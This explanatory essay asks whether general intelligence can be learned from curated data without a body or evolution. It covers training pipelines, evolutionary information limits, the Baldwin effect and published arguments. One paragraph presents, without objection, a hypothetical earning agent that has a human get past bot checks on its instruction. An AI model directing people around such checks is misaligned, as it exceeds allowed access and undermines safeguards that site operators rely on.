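# Can General Intelligence Be Learned from Curated Data, Without a Body or an Evolutionary History?

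## What the question asks

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, or to learn new ones quickly, rather than do one job well. Humans, the standard example, come from a lineage that adapted to the physical world over hundreds of millions of years, and each human then spends years moving around in that world with a body. The most capable AI systems of 2026, large language models (LLMs), got their abilities from training instead. Engineers first train these neural networks to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of recorded material, and usually train them further afterwards. This material is an example of curated data, which is recorded text, images, video or exercises that people, or tools built by people, have selected, cleaned and arranged for training. The question is whether training on curated data can lead to general intelligence without either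 a body or a substitute for evolution.

One difficulty is that human intelligence is the only case available for study, as Bakshi points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). From one case alone, nobody can tell which features, such as the ancestry, the body or the long childhood, were necessary and which just happened to be there.

### Two meanings of general intelligence

People who argue about this question often mean different things by "general intelligence". One meaning is how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalized this meaning in 2007. According to Bakshi's summary, they defined intelligence as performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment here is anything that responds to a learner's actions.

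The other meaning, efficiency at acquiring new skills, comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Roughly, this is the skill that a system reaches on unfamiliar tasks, with more credit for tasks further from what it has met, divided by the priors and experience it needed to get there. Priors are whatever the system had before it started learning the task, whether built in, inherited or learned earlier, and experience is the data it saw while learning. The measure divides by both because skill alone can mislead. With unlimited priors or training data, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, in the words of ARC Prize, which runs tests based on Chollet's definition.

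A system can score high on breadth and low on efficiency, or the reverse. A model that answers exam questions in fifty subjects after training on trillions of words has breadth. But it has little efficiency if each subject took an enormous number of examples and a fifty-first would take as many again. A toddler has little breadth but learns efficiently. She cannot read or add, but she will work out a new toy by poking at it, watching another child or following a parent's instructions.

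Homing pigeons show why the calculation should include priors. A pigeon can find its way home over more than 100 kilometres, but in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) would not call the individual bird intelligent for this, because evolution gave the skill to the whole species. They also cite the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who drew an older distinction similar to Chollet's between crystallized abilities such as vocabulary and fluid ones, which a person uses on novel problems where prior knowledge helps very little.

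*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while the efficiency definition can be narrowed until it measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Bakshi tries to combine the two by defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given sufficient time and information. But if "sufficient" can mean any amount, the definition no longer requires efficiency, because a learner that needs a million examples per skill still qualifies.

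How quickly LLMs seem to learn also depends a good deal on whether their initial training counts as experience or as a prior, comparable to what an animal inherits. Someone who counts it as experience will find an LLM a very slow learner, while someone who treats it as a prior will look only at how fast the trained model picks up something new, and may judge it much more favorably.

### How developers make a leading model in 2026

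The work starts with collecting data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, but no video or audio, for Claude Opus 5, a model the American company released in July 2026. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, licensed datasets, chats that users allowed the company to use, acquired physical texts, and synthetic data generated by other AI models. Anthropic also removed duplicates and filtered the material, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives more exact figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reporting 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 190,000 years to read the larger amount.

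Next comes pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The network's internal settings start out as random numbers. It receives a stretch of text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the settings so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of N tokens, the quantity to make small, the loss, is

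$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's settings, x_t for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability that the model gave that token after seeing everything before it. The formula takes the logarithm of each probability, flips the sign, and averages the results over the text. Suppose the text reads "the glass fell off the table and shattered", and treat the last word as one token. The penalty for that token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The formula contains no term for truth or understanding. The model learns what it does about glasses because that knowledge improves its predictions.

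In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) class learning from curated data as learning from observation. The learner takes in data that somebody else chose and has no built-in way to decide what to look at next.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is unusually open about the later stages of training. The team first trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, a stage that gave the model most of its knowledge and used most of the computing power. They then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated long documents, code, worked reasoning, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Synthetic text was a substantial part of the training data, since the team's pipelines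 produced about 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations. The model still learns by prediction, but the text now consists of examples of the behaviour developers want, such as a request followed by a good answer or a software problem followed by a working fix.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model tries things, and training strengthens the actions that earn reward. Written out term by term, the aim that Dupoux and colleagues give for learning from action is to make this sum of rewards as large as possible:

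$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

The policy π is the learner's way of choosing an action a_t in state s_t, and r_t is the reward for that action. T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over possible outcomes. On a programming task, the reward might be 1 at the last step if the finished program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Such tasks suit the method because a computer can check the result.

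The *K2-Horizon* team ran this stage separately in five domains: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following, which included learning when not to answer. In each, the model acted in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer system), with a search engine or with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and the team updated the model to favour what had worked. They then merged the five specialists into one model and ran a last round of demonstrations. The order varies between developers. In the *DeepSeek-V4* pipeline, demonstrations come before reinforcement learning. This pipeline also produces a specialist for each domain, and a single model then learns to imitate them all.

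This last kind of training already goes beyond a fixed dataset. The exercises count as curated data because people choose them and build the checks. But the model generates its own attempts during training, and the environment responds to them, so a better model will produce different attempts and get different responses. Saying that today's systems learned from curated data alone is therefore accurate for pretraining but a simplification for the finished product.

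Once released, a model also learns "essentially nothing" from what happens to it, as Dupoux and colleagues put it. To adapt it, human experts have to train it again. They can use chats with users to train a later model, but the model that had the conversation does not change.

### Four degrees of contact with a world

Much of the disagreement is about how closely a learner has to deal with a world outside its data. It helps to separate four degrees of contact:

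- Recorded data only. The learner receives text, images or video, and nothing it does affects what comes next. Pretraining is of this kind.
- Acting in a digital environment. The learner runs commands, searches the web or plays a game, and something answers. Here the possible moves are often few and the state of things is easy to track, which is why Dupoux and colleagues consider chess and video games comparatively easy places to learn by acting.
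- A simulated body. The learner moves limbs and receives sensory signals inside a physics simulator. A fall costs nothing and the simulator can run faster than real time, but the physics is only as good as the program. Some humanoid robots have practised walking this way before going out onto real terrain.
- A physical body. The learner has real sensors and motors, and time runs at its usual speed. Dupoux and colleagues put the degrees of freedom, the separate ways in which a body can move, at roughly 200 to 300 for robotics or animation, and the number of possible actions grows exponentially with them.

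Acting and being exposed to physical things are separate, so these cases don't form a sequence in which each includes the one before. A model working in a software sandbox gets feedback on its own actions, but that feedback doesn't involve friction or gravity. Video shows friction and gravity at work, but a model trained on it takes no actions. Only a body, whether real or (to a degree) simulated, combines the two.

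### A glass pushed off a table

Suppose somebody pushes a drinking glass off the edge of a kitchen table. What could a learner get from each kind of contact?

Text contains a great deal about such events, but the coverage is uneven. Novels describe glasses shattering, and web pages explain how to get splinters out of a carpet. From a physics textbook, a reader can work out that a glass falling from a 75-centimetre table hits the floor about 0.4 seconds later at nearly 4 metres a second. Writers mostly skip what nobody finds worth mentioning, such as how far a glass can stick out over an edge before it tips, or all the times somebody nudged a glass and it stayed where it was. Learning from text also raises the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the link between symbols and the things they stand for, and in Bakshi's version the problem is whether a model's internal tokens connect to anything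 beyond other tokens. A text-only model can relate "glass" to "fragile" and "fragile" to "careful", but a critic will ask how any of these words connect to an actual glass.

Video adds the event itself, without anyone having to describe it. To predict later frames from earlier ones, a model has to learn something about support, falling and breaking. Dupoux and colleagues think that infants learn a model of the world partly by watching in this way, which would explain why "impossible" events and magic tricks surprise them. Watching is a much weaker way to learn about causes. In home videos, a hand moving quickly towards a glass is often followed by a crash. The person may have knocked the glass over, or may have been trying to catch it when it was already falling. A learner that only tracks which events occur together might conclude that reaching quickly towards a glass makes it break.

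A learner with a hand can test this by pushing the glass, leaving it alone, and comparing the results. In the notation from earlier, a viewer learns which state tends to follow which, while the pusher learns how the next state depends on both the present state and its own action a_t. The pusher also learns things that a camera shows only indirectly, such as how heavy the glass is, how well it grips the table, and that it tends to slide when pushed near the base and tip when pushed near the rim. But some glasses will break. Learning by action also often takes large numbers of trials, even for simple tasks, and Dupoux and colleagues count this among its main limitations. A simulated hand avoids the breakage, but it teaches only the friction that the programmers put in.

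Dupoux and colleagues note that no animal begins life with a randomly initialised network, and that evolution can supply ready-made detectors for heights and looming objects, among other things. A newborn animal may therefore be wary of a table's edge, and flinch from something flying at its face, before it has seen anything fall. It is less clear how much else it starts with. Infants' surprise at impossible events could come from watching the world, but a well-known 2017 account by Brenden Lake and colleagues, which Bakshi cites, holds that a grasp of everyday physics is among the things any human-like learner must start with. An LLM starts pretraining with random weights and whatever the engineers put into its design.

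Researchers disagree about which of these contributions a machine can do without. Some hold that curated data is enough, because the records already contain, directly or by implication, what a general intelligence needs, and a sufficiently large and well-trained model can extract it. Others think that evolution's contribution must be reproduced, since an animal learns as fast as it does only because its far longer evolutionary history prepared it to. A third group says that intelligence needs a body. Pothos and Widdows come close to this view, attributing the current limitations of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. A fourth view is that a learner needs its own experience but no body. It has to act and find out what happens, but it can do that in a computer system as well as in the physical world.

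## How natural selection differs from training on a dataset

Natural selection and pretraining both turn something incompetent into something competent through a very long series of small changes. How far this resemblance goes matters for judging whether training can do what evolution did, or make it unnecessary.

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ in their genes. Members that survive and reproduce more than others leave more copies of their genes, so those genes become more common. Mutation adds new variants, and in sexual species mating reshuffles the existing ones (recombination). Pretraining, by contrast, adjusts one network's weights, the internal settings that determine what it predicts.

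| | Natural selection | Pretraining on a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genomes in a population | The weights of one network |
| Learning signal | Survival and number of offspring | An error for every token |
| Source of the changes | Random mutation, and recombination in sexual species | A calculation of which change to each weight would reduce the error |
| Source of the problems | A changing world, including rivals that adapt | A fixed sample of recorded material |
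| What carries over | Genes, and in some species habits that the young copy | All the weights |
| Who chooses the problems | Nobody | The developers |

Pretraining has a large advantage over natural selection in how it finds improvements. For every weight, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right token more probable, then moves all the weights, often billions of them, a little in the helpful direction. In natural selection, a mutation arises whether or not it would help, and the only test is how well the organism carrying it survives and reproduces.

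Anyone with a trained network's file can make an exact copy of everything it learned, but what an animal learns is lost when it dies unless other animals pick it up. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, describe an obstacle to passing on learned skills through the genes. An organism would have to work out which genetic change would produce the skill by reasoning backwards from a finished brain, through learning and development, to the DNA. This is very hard because the path from genes to behaviour is so complicated and so much affected by chance.

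Natural selection seems to be a better source of problems than a dataset, because competing species can make each other's problems harder. When hares get faster, foxes have more trouble catching them, and faster foxes are then harder for hares to escape. Dupoux and colleagues point to the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, when some animals developed better senses and limbs while predation and competition increased. They add that the link between complex surroundings and complex brains is still controversial. A web page, however, stays the same no matter how well a model predicts it. Developers can put harder material into the next dataset, or use reinforcement learning in an environment that reacts to the model, but they have to find or build the harder problems themselves.

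Because evolution has no chooser, nothing steers it towards intelligence. Dupoux and colleagues note that organisms without brains still make up most of the planet's biomass. Selection fits organisms to where they live. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) gives the example of a cactus, from which an observer can infer that the local environment is dry. Pretraining fits a network to what people recorded, which covers far more subjects than any one habitat, but only as people described or photographed them.

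### Two loops

Evolution also has a faster process running inside it. Genes give an animal a body and a brain, and the animal then learns with that brain for as long as it lives. The slow process that shapes the learner is the outer loop, and the learner's own learning is the inner loop. Dupoux and colleagues write the combination as an optimisation problem. Simplified to a single set of settings for the learner, and with a fitness to maximise where they minimise a loss, it looks like this:

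$$\theta_0 = \mathrm{Init}(\phi), \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \mathrm{Update}_\phi(\theta_i, \mathrm{Env})$$

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi F(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K)$$

The outer parameters φ correspond to an animal's genes. They determine the learner's settings at birth, θ_0, and the rule by which it learns from its environment, Env. The life ends after K steps, and F measures how well it went. Only this result affects φ. The second line describes the best possible φ, which evolution approaches over many generations but may never reach.

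A whole life is therefore one data point for the outer loop. Over millions of moments, a fox may learn where the water is, which berries make it ill and how close it can get to a farm. Selection depends only on the outcome, such as four surviving cubs, which doesn't show which of the fox's habits helped. Luck also affects the outcome, since a well-adapted fox can die in a flood. According to Dupoux and colleagues, running both loops on a computer would require millions of simulated lives with millions of data points in each, for a total of at least a trillion learning steps.

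In pretraining, by contrast, the weights get feedback at every position in the text. If the text describes a glass that fell and shattered, training can correct the prediction of "shattered" separately from the prediction of "fell".

### How many bits a generation can add

Information theory can quantify this difference. One bit is the information needed to halve the possibilities. The blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies this to a species in which two parents have 16 children on average. For the population to stay the same size, only two of the 16 can reproduce. That halves the number three times, which is three bits of selection pressure. Much of that pressure may have no effect, because many of the deaths have little to do with genes.

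In 1999, the physicist David MacKay estimated that a population can gain up to about one bit of information per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, and on the order of √G bits with recombination, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Peck and Waxman put the human sequence at about 700 megabytes and report that at least 7% of it, or 49 megabytes, is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually reduce fitness. For those 49 megabytes, or about 390 million bits, MacKay's formula would give roughly 20,000 bits per generation, or 2.5 kilobytes.

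This figure is probably too high. MacKay's model adds up the contributions of separate genes as if the value of one never depended on another, but in real organisms it very often does. Peck and Waxman show how much these interactions can matter using the NK model, a standard mathematical model of evolution. In their example, selection acts on a random genome of five million DNA letters until no change to a single letter would improve it. If the letters don't interact, selection changes about three quarters of them and reaches the best possible genome. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, evolution stops after about 17 changes, leaving nearly the whole genome as random as before. Yet any further change to a single letter would do harm, so counting the letters under purifying selection would give ten million bits for this genome. The 49 megabytes come from the same kind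 of count, so they may also be far too high. Real genomes presumably lie somewhere between no interaction and complete interaction.

A more general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely makeup of a population away from what chance alone would produce. The gain in one generation, ΔD, then obeys

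$$\Delta D \le kN\,\langle C\rangle, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g\, w_g \log_2 w_g$$

Here N is the population size, x_g is the fraction with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. C measures how much fitness varies, and the angle brackets denote its expected value. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 if selection acts on both parents. Suppose half of 10,000 asexual organisms have 10% more offspring than average and the other half have 10% fewer. C is then about 0.007, and the upper limit is about 72 bits per generation. The actual gain can be much smaller. If the two halves differ in one gene with two variants, selection can't specify more than one bit of the genotype, however long it continues.

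Worden's 1995 limit was much lower than MacKay's, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. Hledík and colleagues attribute such strict limits to calculations that left out chance. In their analysis, weak selection can accumulate up to N bits per unit of C, but extremely strong selection on a single gene accumulates only one bit per unit. Traits that depend on many genes with small effects therefore take little selection to improve. Selection also has to keep removing harmful mutations to preserve past gains, whereas a network's weights need no further training to preserve them once they are saved to disk.

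The signal in a training run is easier to count than the signal in natural selection. Measured with base-2 logarithms, the penalty for each token is one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 6.6 bits if the probability was one in a hundred. Not all of this stays in the weights. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the AI researcher, Patel calculates a figure of 0.07 bits per token for a version of Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion weights that trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The figure is the size of the weights divided by the number of tokens, so it measures how much the weights could store per token, not how much the model learned.

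The estimates of how much information selection adds in one generation range from a small fraction of a bit to thousands of bits, while the model's weights have room for less than a tenth of a bit per training token. A generation may therefore add far more than a token does, but this training run contained 15 trillion tokens, and a human generation takes more than twenty years. The weights have room for about a trillion bits, far more than a genome could hold. Even at 20,000 bits per generation, selection would need more than 50 million generations to supply that many.

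Bits aren't all equally useful, though. A bit in the genome that affects how a brain learns may matter in every situation the animal meets, while many of the bits in a language model's weights store facts that are rarely needed, such as a little-known actor's birthday. Counting bits can show that training has a far richer signal than natural selection, but not that training has already supplied what evolution did.

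### How learning can guide evolution

Hinton and Nowlan tested the Baldwin effect, an idea from 1896 named after one of the people who proposed it. According to this idea, learning, the inner loop, can help keep an animal alive and also steer evolution, the outer loop, even though learned skills don't enter the genes.

Each organism in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation has a small neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene of 1 means the connection is present, 0 means it is absent, and "?" means it has a switch that the organism can set by learning. Only one of the 2^20 possible wirings, a little over a million, improves reproduction. A network with 19 of the 20 connections right has no reproductive advantage over one with none right. The organism learns by setting all its switches at random on every trial, and it stops if it finds the good wiring.

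Suppose an organism has ten correct genes and ten question marks. Each trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so an organism with time for a thousand trials has about a 62% chance of finding the good wiring in its lifetime. With eleven correct genes and nine question marks, the chance rises to about 86%. Each additional correct gene therefore helps, whereas without learning none would help until all 20 were correct. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

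In the simulation, the population with learning found the good wiring after far fewer organisms than the million or so that a blind search would need. Without learning, evolution never solved the problem. Even an organism with all 20 genes right would usually mate with one that lacked them, and the combination would break up in their offspring. Such an organism had on average fewer than one equally good offspring without learning, and more than one with it. Some question marks remained, because once there were only a few, a handful of trials was enough to set the switches and there was little pressure to specify them genetically.

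When an organism learns, natural selection still gets only one result per life, but that result reflects a search through many wirings. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that in a hard search, one learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a whole new organism, and takes far less time and energy.

"How Learning Can Guide Evolution" deliberately uses an extreme case. The Baldwin effect matters little if evolution can already reach a good design by small improvements, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that nobody knows how often real evolution can do this. The organism must also be able to recognise success before learning can guide anything.

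### What corresponds to evolution in AI

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He compared the structure of this child machine to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

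This keeps the two loops, since the experimenter changes the learner and then sees how well it learns. It differs from the natural selection column of the table in almost every other way. The changes are deliberate, someone chooses the problems, and the experimenter can examine what went wrong instead of just counting offspring. Dupoux and colleagues similarly see the evolutionary timescale of present-day AI mostly in ordinary research practice, where many teams publish their work and share code. That adds something like a population, in which good designs spread because other laboratories copy them.

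In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes developed the comparison in more detail in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In his analogy, the genome is like the code that engineers write, an animal's learning during its life is like training, and an adult's way of thinking is like the trained model, so the engineers do evolution's job. He was arguing against the idea that an automated search will do most of the design work and produce a generally intelligent algorithm that its makers don't understand, as evolution produced the brain.

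Byrnes mainly argues that automated search suits algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs, because the search has to run its candidates many times. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and they rest on fairly simple principles, so people can design them. He adds that people had designed every well-known learning algorithm themselves, just as the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds without evolving aircraft over many generations. To explain why evolution still took billions of years to produce a technological civilisation, he says that a capable learning algorithm also needs the right rewards, size and surroundings, including a culture full of ideas, which early humans lacked but machines can now learn from.

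This proposal matches the division of labour in the table. Engineers specify how a network starts and how it learns, as genes do for a brain, and training then fills in the rest. The starting points match less well, because a newborn animal already has working reflexes and preferences, whereas the engineers' code starts an LLM off with random weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is also an awkward case, since an automated search had produced its ability to learn, in a sense, from the text in its prompt. Byrnes didn't count this ability because he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI by itself.

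In an interview, Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", the version that is practical with today's technology. He gave the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It can't have learned to run in that time, so evolution must have built in most of the skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, but training a network to imitate internet documents gives them a starting point with a lot built in, and reinforcement learning can continue from there. Karpathy compares the result to a ghost or spirit rather than an animal, because it comes from imitating what people wrote. He considers it a different kind of intelligence, which developers might make somewhat more animal-like over time.

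Patel objected that evolution passes down a way of acquiring knowledge more than knowledge itself, while pretraining fills a model with facts. Karpathy agreed that the difference matters but replied that pretraining also develops internal procedures for solving problems and for learning from the text in the model's context window. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", because he suspects that models rely too heavily on what they have memorized.

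The training formula gives his reply some support. Every prediction depends on the earlier tokens in the same text, so weights that make better use of those tokens reduce later errors. If each document counts as a very short life, pretraining rewards networks for learning quickly within it. Unlike natural selection, though, pretraining gives the reward at every token rather than at the end, stores facts in the weights along with ways of learning, and uses a fixed sample of problems. It mainly reproduces one item in the natural selection column, the end product, which is a learner that doesn't start from nothing.

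Byrnes treats the training text as the model's own experience, while Karpathy treats much of it as a substitute for evolutionary history. On either view, the model has no rivals that make its problems harder as they improve, unless developers build such rivals into its training.

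## The view that curated data is enough

People who think curated data is enough usually judge intelligence more by its breadth than by how much data the learner needed. Some would rely on recorded text alone, while others would add images and exercises, which is closer to what developers do now.

### The argument from prediction

The best-known argument for this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In March 2023, when he was the company's chief scientist, he told Patel that to predict the next token well, a model has to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

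Sutskever reasons that the regularities in text have causes outside the text. People write "shattered" after "the glass fell onto the tiles" because glass is brittle and tiles are hard. A model that somehow represents brittleness can predict both this sentence and a similar one about a flowerpot, whereas memorising sentences about glasses would help only with the first. As a model's predictions improve, he argues, it must represent more of what produced the text, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it.

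Limited storage has a similar effect. The version of Llama 3 mentioned earlier had far too little room in its weights to store its training text word for word, so it had to learn rules that cover many cases. Sutskever describes this process as compression.

Patel asked how a model that imitates people could surpass them. Sutskever replied that someone could ask a good enough model what a person with far greater insight would do. No such person wrote any of the training text, but the model could extrapolate from what it had learned about how ordinary people's characteristics affect their behaviour. He expected this to work fairly well, up to a limit.

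Much depends on how accurate the predictions have to be, because real models predict imperfectly and can also reduce their errors with shortcuts. Novelists mostly mention a glass near the edge of a table when it is about to fall, so a model could predict the fall from that pattern without knowing anything about balance. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), describe a case involving BERT, an early language model that did surprisingly well on a test of following arguments. Two researchers then added negated versions of the questions, so that the words BERT had relied on no longer favoured either answer, and its score fell to chance. BERT was much smaller than today's models, so this result doesn't show that they use shortcuts too. Only experiments on a model's internal representations can show what it has learned instead of shortcuts.

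Sutskever has stopped short of claiming that prediction alone is enough. In 2023 he thought it quite likely that AGI would take a somewhat different form. In November 2025, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

### The argument from the cultural record

In the same interview, Sutskever described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Those people had bodies and an evolutionary history. The second argument is that their writing passes on much of what their ancestors had to learn by trial and error.

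*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, makes this more plausible. It argues that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to learning from one another over many generations. One example is bitter cassava, a root that can cause cyanide poisoning. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the pulp for two days before baking it. No individual could easily work out this procedure, because boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, while the slow poisoning may take years to show. Someone who copies the whole procedure stays healthy without knowing why it works.

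If much of human competence consists of procedures like this, a model trained on text can start with the results of many past trials, far more than any one person could draw on. In *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng estimates that a child hears about 10 million words a year, while GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion. Ng concludes that evolution's order, with senses and movement first and language last, may not be the most efficient for an engineered system. He still calls the world as seen only through text "impoverished".

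Henrich's account also gives reasons to doubt that curated data is enough. The people he describes have evolved brains and learn largely by watching and joining in. A girl learning to prepare cassava can see how finely her mother grates it and feel when the pulp is ready, but a written recipe leaves out much of this. Discovering a better method still requires someone to prepare the root differently and see whether people fall ill.

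Traits that evolution built into everyone may be even harder to find in text, because writers seldom need to explain them. Sutskever mentions a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve little puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolved emotions give people a running sense of whether things are going well. He thinks a model might pick up something equivalent from pretraining, but doesn't consider this obvious.

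### Functionalism

Both arguments work only if intelligence does not require a particular history or material. Functionalists hold that it does not, because they define a mental state by how it responds to inputs, affects other states and contributes to behaviour. On this view, two systems organised in the same way would be equally intelligent, even if one evolved and the other was trained in a data centre.

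Sutskever relied on a similar idea in the Stanford eCorner talk *Inside OpenAI* (2023). He suggested that if artificial neurons aren't that different from biological ones, then a large network that guesses the next word very well may not be that different from a person speaking.

Functionalism removes an objection to the view, but it doesn't show that training on text will produce the right organisation. Matching behaviour doesn't show this either. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough table of stored replies could in principle handle any typed conversation without being at all intelligent. A functionalist can agree, since looking up an answer is a different process from working it out. So a functionalist who calls an LLM intelligent has to say something about what happens inside it, as well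 as how well it answers.

### Ma and Narayanan on intelligence without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that an agent with four properties would satisfy all five published definitions of intelligence they consider, including those of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet. The properties are motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. Ma and Narayanan then ask whether each property requires embodiment, which they define as presence in the physical world, or only grounding, a consistent causal link between symbols and something outside them.

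Motivation requires an agent to rank some situations above others. A pure predictor learns which symbols tend to follow which, but nothing in those patterns makes one outcome better than another, so the ranking must come from elsewhere. In animals, it comes from the need to survive. Ma and Narayanan treat survival as just a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, and they think a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could also supply the ranking.

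Prediction, they argue, needs neither a body nor grounding, because LLMs already predict language extremely well from its statistics.

To learn what causes what, an agent has to act, see what changes, and act again. Some researchers argue that without this loop, a program can mimic patterns but can't generalise beyond its training. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it can be digital.

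To learn from experience, a system must be able to tell good states from bad ones, which again requires grounding. It also needs a method for reaching the better states. Reinforcement learning provides such a method, and programs without bodies have used it to surpass humans at chess and Go.

To illustrate the result, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that uses the internet, keeps its memory in files and writes its own tools. A cooperative human gives it the goal of earning a certain sum by a deadline. The agent might sell code fixes or small software tools, compare the returns and expand whatever pays best. The human transfers money or gets past bot checks when the agent says to, but contributes no ideas.

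This is an argument against needing a body, but it gives little support to learning from recordings alone. Ma and Narayanan hold that recorded text is enough for only one of the four properties, prediction, and that causality and learning from experience both require an environment that responds to the agent. Anyone who accepts their whole argument therefore has to add interaction to recorded data. A defender of recorded data could dispute the step about causality, since text contains many reports of what happened when other people tried things.

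Developers already let models act in sandboxes during training. After release the weights stay fixed, but Ma and Narayanan also count changes to "external states" as learning, so an agent that writes itself useful notes might still be learning by their definition.

They also concede a lot about bodies. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because a consistent digital environment as rich as the physical world would be so hard to build. This reason fits poorly with their own example, the internet, which already exists. They also say that a system could in theory learn physical intuition from recordings, but that a body may be the only practical way to get it. Their main answer is that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, because an agent that never deals with the physical world has no use for it. That won't persuade anyone who thinks a general intelligence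 should be able to do physical tasks, such as clearing a table.

### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current LLMs are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. If they are right, LLMs have already learned general intelligence from curated data.

Chen and colleagues look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test, where people exchange text with a machine and a human and try to tell which is which. In one such test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes olympiad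 medals and doctoral-level problems, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. They think leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require efficient learning. A chess master who needed ten years to learn is, they say, as good as one who needed one year, whereas Chollet's definition would distinguish between the two.

Chen and colleagues give three examples in reply to the objection that intelligence requires a body. People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence. Chen and colleagues conclude that demanding a body shows a bias towards humans that people seem to apply only to AI.

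Will Conner, another participant in the Daily Nous discussion, objects that people usually require a body because they think general intelligence depends on feedback from an environment, not because they think bodies are special in themselves. The examples also concern minds that have already formed. Hawking could move normally until he was about twenty, the brain in the vat presumably once had a body, and the alien presumably evolved. The examples show that someone can use intelligence with very little movement, but not that a system can acquire it that way. Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't show that recorded data was enough, because leading LLMs have also had reinforcement learning.

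There are two objections to inferring intelligence from behaviour. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we need not credit LLMs with understanding, because their known mechanism, statistical optimisation of token prediction, already explains what they do. This doesn't seem to follow, because the training objective explains why the weights changed but not what the resulting network computes. Also, if knowing a system's mechanism ruled out intelligence, a complete neuroscience would rule it out in humans.

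Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more convincingly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the same answer can come from different processes. People and LLMs often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. Such differences may not affect a benchmark score, but they could matter a great deal on an unfamiliar problem.

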